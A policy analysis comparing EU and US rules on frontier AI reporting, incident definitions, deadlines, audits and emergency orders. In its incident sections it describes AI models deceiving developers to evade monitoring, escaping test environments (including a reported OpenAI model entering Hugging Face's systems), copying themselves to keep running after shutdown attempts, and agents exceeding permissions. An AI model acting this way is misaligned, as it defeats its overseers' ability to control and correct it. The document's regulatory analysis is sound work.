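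The case for giving U.S. officials copies of developers' EU reports depends on how well those officials protect them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, which reproduces the EU AI Act's confidentiality rules, requires authorities to request only data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. If Congress required copies without a similar deletion rule, they could outlast the European ones. The American copies would also attract spies, because a model report describes how the developer protects its weights. Officials could read the most sensitive passages at the developer's offices without taking a copy. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers impose such conditions on the auditors who check their compliance.

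Developers can also redact too much. In California, a developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, but it does not routinely send that text to the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive the full text, but developers could redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could include much of what outside researchers want to examine. The bill includes a procedure for reviewing overbroad redactions in the outside assessments of the largest developers, but not in frameworks and transparency reports.

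Public-records laws could also expose confidential filings. SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries from California's Public Records Act. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, as worded, exempts material from the federal Freedom of Information Act only if the Under Secretary receives it under section 5, on independent verification. The exemption therefore does not cover the quarterly summaries and unredacted frameworks, which fall under section 4.

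Those filings would still have some protection under the Freedom of Information Act, which has a general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information that a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. But developers might have to go to court over each request to defend their claim that the information is confidential.

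The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the quarterly summaries, and each state has its own records law. Congress could close both gaps by extending the exemption to section 4 and requiring any state that opts in to keep the reports confidential. A duplicate-filing law would need the same protection from the start, because EU model reports contain far more than the quarterly summaries.

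### Limits on compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own services, provided the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Release dates, supported languages and most customer documentation fit that description fairly well, but a risk assessment fits it less well because the developer has to give an opinion about what might go wrong.

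Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how serious this objection could be. The court found it probably unconstitutional to require social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It reached the same conclusion about a law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the state on request, even though the state would have kept them confidential. A developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to a compulsory report on catastrophic risk.

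There is a good reply to this objection for the risks that the American laws cover. The Ninth Circuit cases concerned companies' judgments about other people's lawful speech, and the court suspected that the state was using the reports to influence what the companies allowed. By contrast, a report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen describes how a product behaves in a test. The government also has an unusually strong interest in preventing mass deaths, and a law that covers only very serious harms is easier to defend as narrow.

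The reply is weaker for some of the risks the EU covers. A report on political manipulation or threats to freedom of expression would look much more like the social media reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected. Congress would therefore face less legal risk if it matched the EU's reporting requirements only for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Duplicate filing is slightly different because the developer would hand over a document it had already written for someone else. That lowers the burden, but the developer would still be compelled to file, and the copy would include its opinions on manipulation. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting developers cut those passages from the American copy, but officials would then lose some of the information that makes duplicate filing attractive.

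## Reporting incidents

Developers base their routine reports mostly on tests and plans, while incident reports cover what has gone wrong. Incident reports matter most while someone can still limit the damage. A developer that follows both EU and American rules would report quite different events under each.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it does. Under Article 3(49), as Standard Intelligence summarises it, an incident counts if it leads directly or indirectly to any of these:

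- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death meets the definition, and the word "indirectly" makes it much broader. If a model miscalculated a dose and a patient died because a nurse relied on the figure, the death would still count.

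The safety chapter of the Code (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025) adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that signatories report. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether a person takes them or the model copies them out of secure storage. But the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. A developer could therefore argue that a theft nobody has yet exploited is not a serious incident, because it has not harmed anyone's health, property or rights. That argument would be harder for a signatory to make than for Meta, which did not sign, because signatories have committed to a deadline for reporting such thefts.

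The American term is critical safety incident, and it covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- people lose control of the model;
- the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

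In California, theft of model weights and loss of control count as reportable incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. The same condition appears in the RAISE Act amendments before the New York State Senate (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315.

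The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This is considerably stricter than the state laws, which require developers to report these two events only if someone was hurt.

However, the bill does not define loss of control. A coding agent might delete a folder that its user told it to leave alone, a model under test might find a way onto the open internet, or a model might copy itself to a rented server and keep running after its developer tries to stop it. Almost everyone would call the last of these a loss of control and few would say the same of the first, but the bill's wording could cover both. If one agent session in 100,000 went outside its permissions and a developer ran 50 million sessions a day, a broad reading would produce 500 reportable incidents daily.

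### How quickly developers must report

The AI Act sets no deadline in days, so the EU figures in this table come from the Code. Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Deadline for imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for infrastructure disruption; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | None |
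| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 24 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 24 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | As in Illinois | 24 hours |
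| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | The developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable occurred | Faster, on a schedule the Commerce Secretary sets |

The 24-hour reports under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act go to the police or another suitable authority, not necessarily to the officials in charge of AI. They are also required only for events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition would probably not cover a case where a developer learned that a user was about to poison one person with a model's help.

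CSIS correctly concluded that the EU requires developers to report a broader range of incidents than most U.S. bills do, although the deception category is an exception. Its conclusion that the EU also gives them more time is only partly right. The EU allows more time than the 72-hour rules for all incidents except infrastructure disruption, for which it allows less. It never allows more time than California and usually allows less.

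CSIS's list of deadlines doesn't support its claim that state deadlines are stricter than the EU's. It gives 15 days as the usual figure in California, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill, which would make the EU stricter. But the engrossed Illinois text sets a 72-hour deadline, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act does too. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, CSIS's claim will hold for two of the three state laws for most kinds of incident.

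When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer has good reason to believe on 1 March that an incident has occurred, and its engineers confirm it on 15 March. In New York, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it only discovered the incident on 15 March and had until 30 March. New York nearly adopted California's approach. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely happened, before she agreed to a 72-hour deadline and a reasonable-belief standard.

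A short deadline also has drawbacks, because after three days a developer often knows little about the cause of an incident, and the engineers who could find it may be busy writing to regulators. New York and Illinois partly solve this by requiring very little in the first report and letting the developer amend it.

### Four incidents under each set of rules

The table shows how the rules would apply to a developer that has signed the Code and sells a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in both markets. It assumes that the New York and Illinois laws are in force and that the Commerce Secretary has designated the model under the AI Incident Reporting Act.

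| Incident | EU Code | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, with no harm yet | 5 days | No report | 72 hours | 7 days |
| One person dies after following the model's advice | 10 days | No report | No report | Only if the Secretary adds such cases |
| A hiring tool built on the model discriminates at scale | 15 days | No report | No report | No report |
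| The model leaves its test environment and enters another company's systems, injuring no one | Probably 5 days | Only if it also deceived its developer in a way that shows higher catastrophic risk | Probably 72 hours | Probably 7 days |

An early report is most useful when a model's weights are stolen, because the same thief may be trying to get into other laboratories and officials can warn them. Nobody can recall the stolen copies. Under the three state laws, the developer has to report the theft only once someone has died or been injured, when a warning is much less useful.

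Suppose a man with a heart condition asks a chatbot whether he can combine two medicines, follows its answer and dies. Signatories of the Code must report this if they establish a causal link between the chatbot and the death, or suspect one "with reasonable likelihood". They can't treat every recent user's death as suspicious. If a chatbot had 100 million users and 0.5% of them died each year from any cause, about 1,400 would die every day, many of them after asking it about their health.

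The developer will often hear of such a death from a relative, a journalist or a lawyer. The Code therefore commits signatories to review media and police reports, social media and incident databases, and to help users and customers report problems. The American laws leave individual deaths to the courts, which can compensate a family but handle one case at a time. A developer might not have to report even sixty deaths in sixty separate conversations, because the American threshold applies to a single incident.

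Suppose a recruitment tool built on another company's model discriminates against older applicants by scoring them lower at thousands of employers. This probably breaches EU equality law, but the model's developer may never see the applicants' ages or scores. The tool's maker is more likely to notice, and it will have its own duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act once the rules for high-risk systems apply. The AI Office and a national authority could then receive separate reports on the same event. In the United States, the applicants could sue under employment law, but none of the frontier AI laws would require a report.

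In July 2026, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, and OpenAI published its own account five days later.

Five days is longer than the 72 hours allowed by the FRONTIER Act, but OpenAI might still have met the bill's deadline. The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI had reason to believe it had lost control of a model, regardless of when Hugging Face made its announcement. The bill also requires a confidential report to the government, which a developer could file well before telling the public.

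SB 53 was already in force, but if nobody was injured, it required OpenAI to report to California only if the model had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The Code gives developers five days to report cyberattacks and covers "the entire model lifecycle", which would include testing. But the Act's main duties depend on a model being on the European market, so a developer could dispute whether they extend to an unreleased model.

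Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that the incident had led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek new language on containing models and a September committee vote. Containment rules could make escapes rarer, but whether officials learned of the remaining ones would still depend on the term "loss of control," which the bill does not define.

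### Sending EU incident reports to Washington

Congress could require developers to send CAISI a copy of every incident report they send to the AI Office. New York already has a small rule of this kind. Like California, it lets developers follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers that do so to send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time.

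CAISI would learn from copies of EU incident reports about stolen weights and individual deaths, which the state laws mostly do not cover. The reports would also be much fuller than those under state law. But the EU's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks and thefts of weights is longer than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. The copies would also omit deception that caused no harm and incidents with models not covered in Europe. Some would concern breaches of European law that an American agency could do nothing about. Congress could reduce the number of irrelevant reports by asking only for those on deaths, infrastructure and cybersecurity.

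Thefts by foreign governments would be the hardest cases, because American investigators might want a developer to keep quiet while they watched the thief. The Code lets signatories miss its deadlines only "in exceptional circumstances" and redact an incident report only to comply with other EU law. For model reports, it makes an exception for national security laws that apply to the developer. A similar exception for incident reports would keep companies from having to choose between the FBI and the AI Office, but it would also let the U.S. government prevent Europe from learning about a theft that threatened both.

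Some sharing of incident reports requires no new federal law. California can pass them on to the federal government, and New York can send them to other "governmental entities". But the states define incidents narrowly, so there may be very few reports to share.

### Matching the definitions

Congress could add the most serious EU harms to the four events in the FRONTIER Act, most obviously disruption of critical infrastructure. Suppose criminals use a model to cut a city's power for two days, causing $300 million in damage and a dozen serious injuries. If the disruption was irreversible, a signatory of the Code would have two days to report it to the AI Office. The FRONTIER Act might require no report, because the harm falls below its catastrophic thresholds and the model stayed under the criminals' control.

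Adding individual deaths would be more contentious, since it would extend a law about catastrophes to ordinary product safety. Breaches of fundamental rights would fit worst, because the EU's category depends on European law. The U.S. and the EU could both require reports of stolen weights, cyberattacks, infrastructure disruption and loss of control, and each could add other types of incident.

They would need a usable definition of loss of control. One possible definition is that a model acts outside the permissions its developer or user gave it, and either affects a third party's systems or continues after a person tries to stop it. The coding agent that deleted its own user's folder would not count unless it continued after the user tried to stop it. The model on the rented server would count, as would one that entered Hugging Face's systems. A model that reached the open internet and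 did nothing there would not count, though its developer should still want to know how it got out.

American experience with cyber-incident reporting is a good argument for settling such questions in the statute. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which companies and incidents the duty covered. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to more than 316,000 organisations. Many companies objected that the definitions were too broad. CISA then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, so three and a half years after the law passed, no company yet had to report under it.

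The FRONTIER Act is less exposed to this problem because its four events and its compute threshold are in the bill itself. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set up a way to file reports, but would not first have to decide what an incident is. Congress could let the Under Secretary refine the definitions later but specify that the statutory wording applies until a rule is final. An agency that missed its deadline would then delay only the refinements.

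### One form for both governments

The EU's incident reports are much longer than the American ones. A signatory's first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the available material on the model's role. It also describes the developer's response and the developer's recommendations to the authorities. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

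California, New York and Illinois ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and a short description. On their reporting forms, they also ask whether the event involved internal use of a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar list, and the Under Secretary could add to it by regulation. Developers may amend their U.S. reports but have no fixed duty to explain the cause later, although that explanation is usually the most useful part for preventing a repeat.

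A shared form could put the American fields on the first page and the European ones after it. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday morning that someone has copied its weights. It sends the first page to both governments by Thursday morning, within 72 hours, and completes the European fields by Saturday. It can mark information it doesn't yet have as missing, since the Code already lets signatories do so. If the Under Secretary also adopted the EU's later updates, both governments would receive the root-cause analysis.

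The form would need separate boxes for the EU and U.S. legal tests, because the same event may qualify under one and not the other. Developers would also have to send it directly to both governments. If only the AI Office received it, the U.S. response to an attack on an American company would depend on how quickly officials in Brussels passed it on.

Both sides have already tried to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would let companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. The American cyber law of 2022 exempts a company that has sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency, if that agency has an agreement with CISA. In 2024 the Commission and the U.S. Department of Homeland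 Security published a comparison of the definitions, deadlines and report contents in their cyber-reporting rules. Officials could publish a similar comparison for frontier AI without waiting for Congress.

A common reporting framework published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States and most EU countries, offers a neutral starting point. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the European Commission wants its incident monitoring to match the framework wherever possible. But the Commission's draft guidance does not cover GPAI models, so it does not commit the AI Office to using the framework for them.

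The U.S. government could adopt the OECD's field names with little effort and without accepting a European text. Using the same names would also make it easier to compare incidents across countries. But the framework covers all kinds of AI incidents, so frontier developers would probably need to answer extra questions about weights, safeguards and internal use. The framework also doesn't require developers to report incidents or set a deadline for doing so, so Congress would still have to establish both requirements.

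### What makes people report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to use it, because the agency that received their reports could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which pilots and airlines must report through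 other channels. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

People may fail to report an incident because they don't realize they should, as well as because they fear the consequences. In 2012 the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' incident systems had captured only about 14% of the harm done to patients in a Medicare sample. In most of the missing cases, staff did not think they needed to report the event. Clear definitions and examples would have helped more in those cases than a promise of complete immunity.

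The FRONTIER Act lists reportable events more clearly than many hospitals did, but its incentives resemble those of the FAA's original system. The developer would report to the Under Secretary, whose department writes the rules for safety frameworks. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, and could then sue the developer for violating the bill's reporting section. The reports would be confidential, but that section does not stop anyone from using them as evidence. A company unsure whether an event counts as a loss of control would have a reason to decide that it does not. The possible fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to report gives companies a reason to report, but only if someone could discover the failure.

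According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. American rules for medical devices contain a similar principle. The principle offers some reassurance, but a plaintiff's lawyer does not need an admission if the report explains exactly which safeguard failed.

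Aviation's solution doesn't transfer completely, because it protects individual pilots, who risk their careers by reporting, while the AI laws put the duty to report on companies. Immunity for a whole company could shield executives who had ignored repeated warnings. A more limited rule could keep incident reports out of private lawsuits but let regulators use them to order fixes. Employees could also have their own reporting channel. The FRONTIER Act's confidential mechanism accepts reports from members of the public, who presumably include a developer's engineers, but few engineers would use it without real protection from dismissal.

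**Near misses** would give officials more to learn from, since serious incidents should be rare. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories report a near miss only when it is part of a pattern connected with a serious incident. Under that rule, nobody would have had to report the United crew's near miss until the TWA airliner crashed.

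A duty to report every near miss would go too far, because a popular model refuses dangerous requests constantly and each refusal could count as one. American medical device makers have a more practical test. They report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Congress could require reports on near misses involving model weights or loss of control, and let developers report others voluntarily. CAISI would be a natural recipient for the voluntary reports because, like NASA, it cannot punish the people who send them.

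### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), deals with several of these problems. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsors it, and PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that it was introduced on 25 June, four weeks before the FRONTIER Act.

Despite its name, the bill is mostly about warning signs. Developers would report a model that tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. They would report thefts of weights and credible attempts at theft. They would also have to report certain capabilities, even if nobody had misused them:

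- speeding up serious cyberattacks;
- helping people who otherwise couldn't do so to develop or use weapons capable of serious harm;
- accelerating or automating AI research without prompting, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security.

The bill does not list any of the EU's four harms as a separate category. A developer would have to report that its model could help someone attack a power station, but might not have to report that someone had used an older model to disrupt one. Adopting the bill alone would therefore do little to align the United States with the EU. It would give American officials earlier warnings than the EU's incident reports do, although the EU's model reports should already contain much of the information on capabilities.

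Its near-miss clause is narrower than the Code's definition. It covers a serious event that was reasonably likely and was averted only by luck, a third party, or a user's lack of skill or intent. If the developer's own safeguards stopped the event, the developer doesn't have to report it. This excludes the millions of ordinary refusals, but it also excludes cases where three safeguards failed and the fourth held, which other developers would want to know about.

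The bill gives developers much stronger protection than the FRONTIER Act does. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still act to prevent a danger, enforce the reporting duty itself, and pursue the company with evidence they obtained independently. These protections should make developers more candid. But if a report revealed that a company had ignored its own safety framework for months, the agency responsible for frameworks would have to find proof elsewhere.

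Overreporting is a serious risk. Models often try to get around restrictions during testing. The bill exempts this behaviour only if an evaluation designed to provoke it was the sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would do the same in use. A cautious developer might report every ambiguous case, since the penalty for missing one could reach $2 million a day. Ten congressional leaders and committee chairs would be told of urgent reports within 48 hours and of the rest within 30 days, so many minor reports would quickly exhaust their attention.

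The bill also repeats the mistake of the 2022 cyber law, because no one would have to report until the Commerce Secretary had decided which models and developers it covers. If Congress passed both House bills unchanged, developers would have to file two federal reports on the same theft of model weights, one within 72 hours and one within seven days. Congress would do better to move the near-miss clause and some of the legal protections into the FRONTIER Act, whose definitions would apply sooner.

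### Keeping reports secret and still learning from them

An incident report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, so early publication could help attackers exploit it. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records laws, as would the AI Incident Reporting Act. The FRONTIER Act's exemption would not cover incident reports or the quarterly risk summaries. Congress should extend it to incident reports, particularly if they will contain as much detail as the European ones.

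But if only officials read the reports, other developers can't learn from them, much as TWA's pilots could not learn from United's. California will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary send a similar summary to Congress and the President each year from 2028. With so few frontier developers, anonymity is hard to achieve. If a summary mentioned a theft of model weights, most people in the industry would guess whose they were. Omitting enough detail to prevent this might leave nothing for other developers to learn from.

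A faster alternative would be to send other developers a confidential warning within days that describes the method of attack and the fix but doesn't name the company. CAISI and the AI Office could agree on the wording and send it to developers in the U.S. and Europe. Recipients might still guess the source, but they could check their own systems before they were attacked the same way.

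## Checking how developers manage risk

Developers write their own routine and incident reports, so a government that relies on these reports needs someone to check them. Some checks are much more thorough than others.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a second employee's approval before anyone copies a model's weights off the secure servers. A checker could confirm that the framework exists and contains this rule. An auditor with access to the logs might find that 14 of last year's 900 transfers had no second approval, which would show that the company doesn't always follow the rule. But even perfect compliance wouldn't show that the rule is adequate, because a foreign intelligence service that had stolen two employees' passwords could use one to request a transfer and the other to approve it.

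It is easiest to check whether a developer has a risk management plan, harder to check whether it follows the plan, and hardest to check whether the plan is adequate. Anyone can look for a published plan. Checking compliance requires access to records and staff. Checking adequacy also requires technical expertise and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and governments and developers have no agreed standard for acceptable risk.

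| Rules | Does a framework exist? | Does the developer follow it? | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer gives it to the AI Office | The AI Office can demand records | The AI Office can test the model and require more safeguards |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | The developer publishes it | The state can sue over a breach, but nobody checks routinely | No check |
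| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer publishes it | Independent audit every year from 2028 | No separate check |
| CAISI's testing agreements | No check | No check | Tests provide some evidence but no verdict |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer publishes it | Independent audit every year | Federal minimum requirements, but no routine assessment |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer publishes it | Independent audit every year | Licensed verifier reports at least every six months |

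### What the AI Office can do

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can begin by demanding technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert, and downstream providers can file complaints.

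A provider that breaches its duties, misleads the Office or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a laboratory with a turnover of $15 billion last year, the maximum would be $450 million. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would have to last 450 days, at $1 million a day, to reach the same penalty.

The Office can check adequacy as well as compliance, but it has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Code lets developers define the level of risk they consider acceptable, provided they justify it. To challenge a developer that set lax criteria and followed them, the Office would have to argue that the company was breaking the law despite keeping its commitments.

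Since its first requests for information in August 2026, the Office does not appear to have announced any fines or evaluations under Article 92. In 2025 the Commission said the whole Office had more than 125 staff, including people working on research funding and industrial policy. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

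The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, but the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their upper-tier models. According to CSIS, a developer can go without independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer can't find suitable experts.

The similarity exception applies to one risk at a time. If a new version was much better at hacking but no better at biology, the developer might need outside evaluators only for hacking. The developer decides this itself, but it must explain in the model report why it used no evaluator. To use the other exception, it must have started looking for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

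According to CSIS, companies objected that the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies have a point about the Act's text, but a developer that tests its own model also decides how hard to look for dangerous abilities, and a weak search makes the model look safer.

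### What American officials can check now

Legislators in New York and California proposed outside checks on developers and then removed them. CSIS found that legislators dropped a third-party evaluation requirement from the first version of New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and deleted it before passage. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator.

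Illinois kept the requirement for independent audits. Large frontier developers there will need one every year from 2028, and no other state has such a law. A developer will have operated under the law for at least a year before its first audit is due.

CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release. These agreements give federal experts early access to the most capable models, but developers sign them voluntarily. The tests also measure what a model can do rather than how a company runs itself. A test might show that a model can break into a bank's network, but not whether the developer limits who can use that ability.

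OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's evaluations mandatory. Khan (2026) examined the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would neither delay nor stop releases. Anthropic's own proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Because the two companies disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release, Congress can't simply enact an industry consensus.

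### The FRONTIER Act's audits and verifiers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. But the developer would choose the auditor and could switch to a different one the next year.

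Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only the developer's staff use. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

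The bill defines adequacy as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. One way to compare them, which the bill doesn't prescribe, is to put a dollar value on lives. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or $13 billion at about $13 million per life, which is close to the value the U.S. Department of Transportation has used. The model would pass, though many people would reject that chance of a million deaths whatever the benefits. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $130 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can reliably tell those probabilities apart, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

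If the report was unfavourable, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or would do about the recommendations. The verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. The developer would send the Under Secretary a summary, including that judgment, within 30 days of receiving the original report. It would also publish a redacted version of the report.

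The bill would fine a developer for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports, but the verification section sets no specific fine for leaving inadequate safeguards in place. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to address when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap. If they didn't close it, a developer whose risks were unacceptable but not imminent could answer every report on time and continue without reducing those risks. The EU's Article 93 covers this case better because it lets the AI Office order mitigation.

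As introduced in July, the bill's sections on reporting and verification also give the Under Secretary no general power to investigate. Officials could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance after an incident, and read the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. They would have no comparable power over a mid-tier developer. If an engineer at such a company told them that it had skipped its biological tests, they could not demand the test records, and the next audit might be nine months away. The Attorney General could sue and seek records through the court, but would need enough evidence to bring a case.

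### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users or uses, and would normally cover fine-tuned versions. This power goes further than anything in the EU rules. The AI Office can remove a model from the European market, but Article 93 does not mention stopping a company from training one.

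According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

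Suppose a verifier concludes on 1 March that a model could help an untrained group release a pathogen. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary by 4 March. A provisional order served on 5 March would last until 19 April, and a final order issued on 19 April would last until 18 July. That gives the developer time to fix a faulty safeguard, but it may not be enough if the dangerous ability comes from the model's general knowledge of biology.

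The order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still act on other grounds. In June 2026, the government used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. The bill's hearings and time limits would not necessarily apply to such export controls.

### How reliable developers' own reports are

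Some of the best evidence on self-reporting comes from Anthropic, which has let METR compare parts of its published risk reports with internal information. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The August report raised a subtler problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version acknowledged AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less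 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Nobody caught Anthropic hiding a catastrophe, but the episode matters because a developer that writes its own report can choose wording that keeps it on the favorable side of a threshold, and readers of the public version had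 no way to tell.

Outside readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. That right is a sensible minimum for any outside check.

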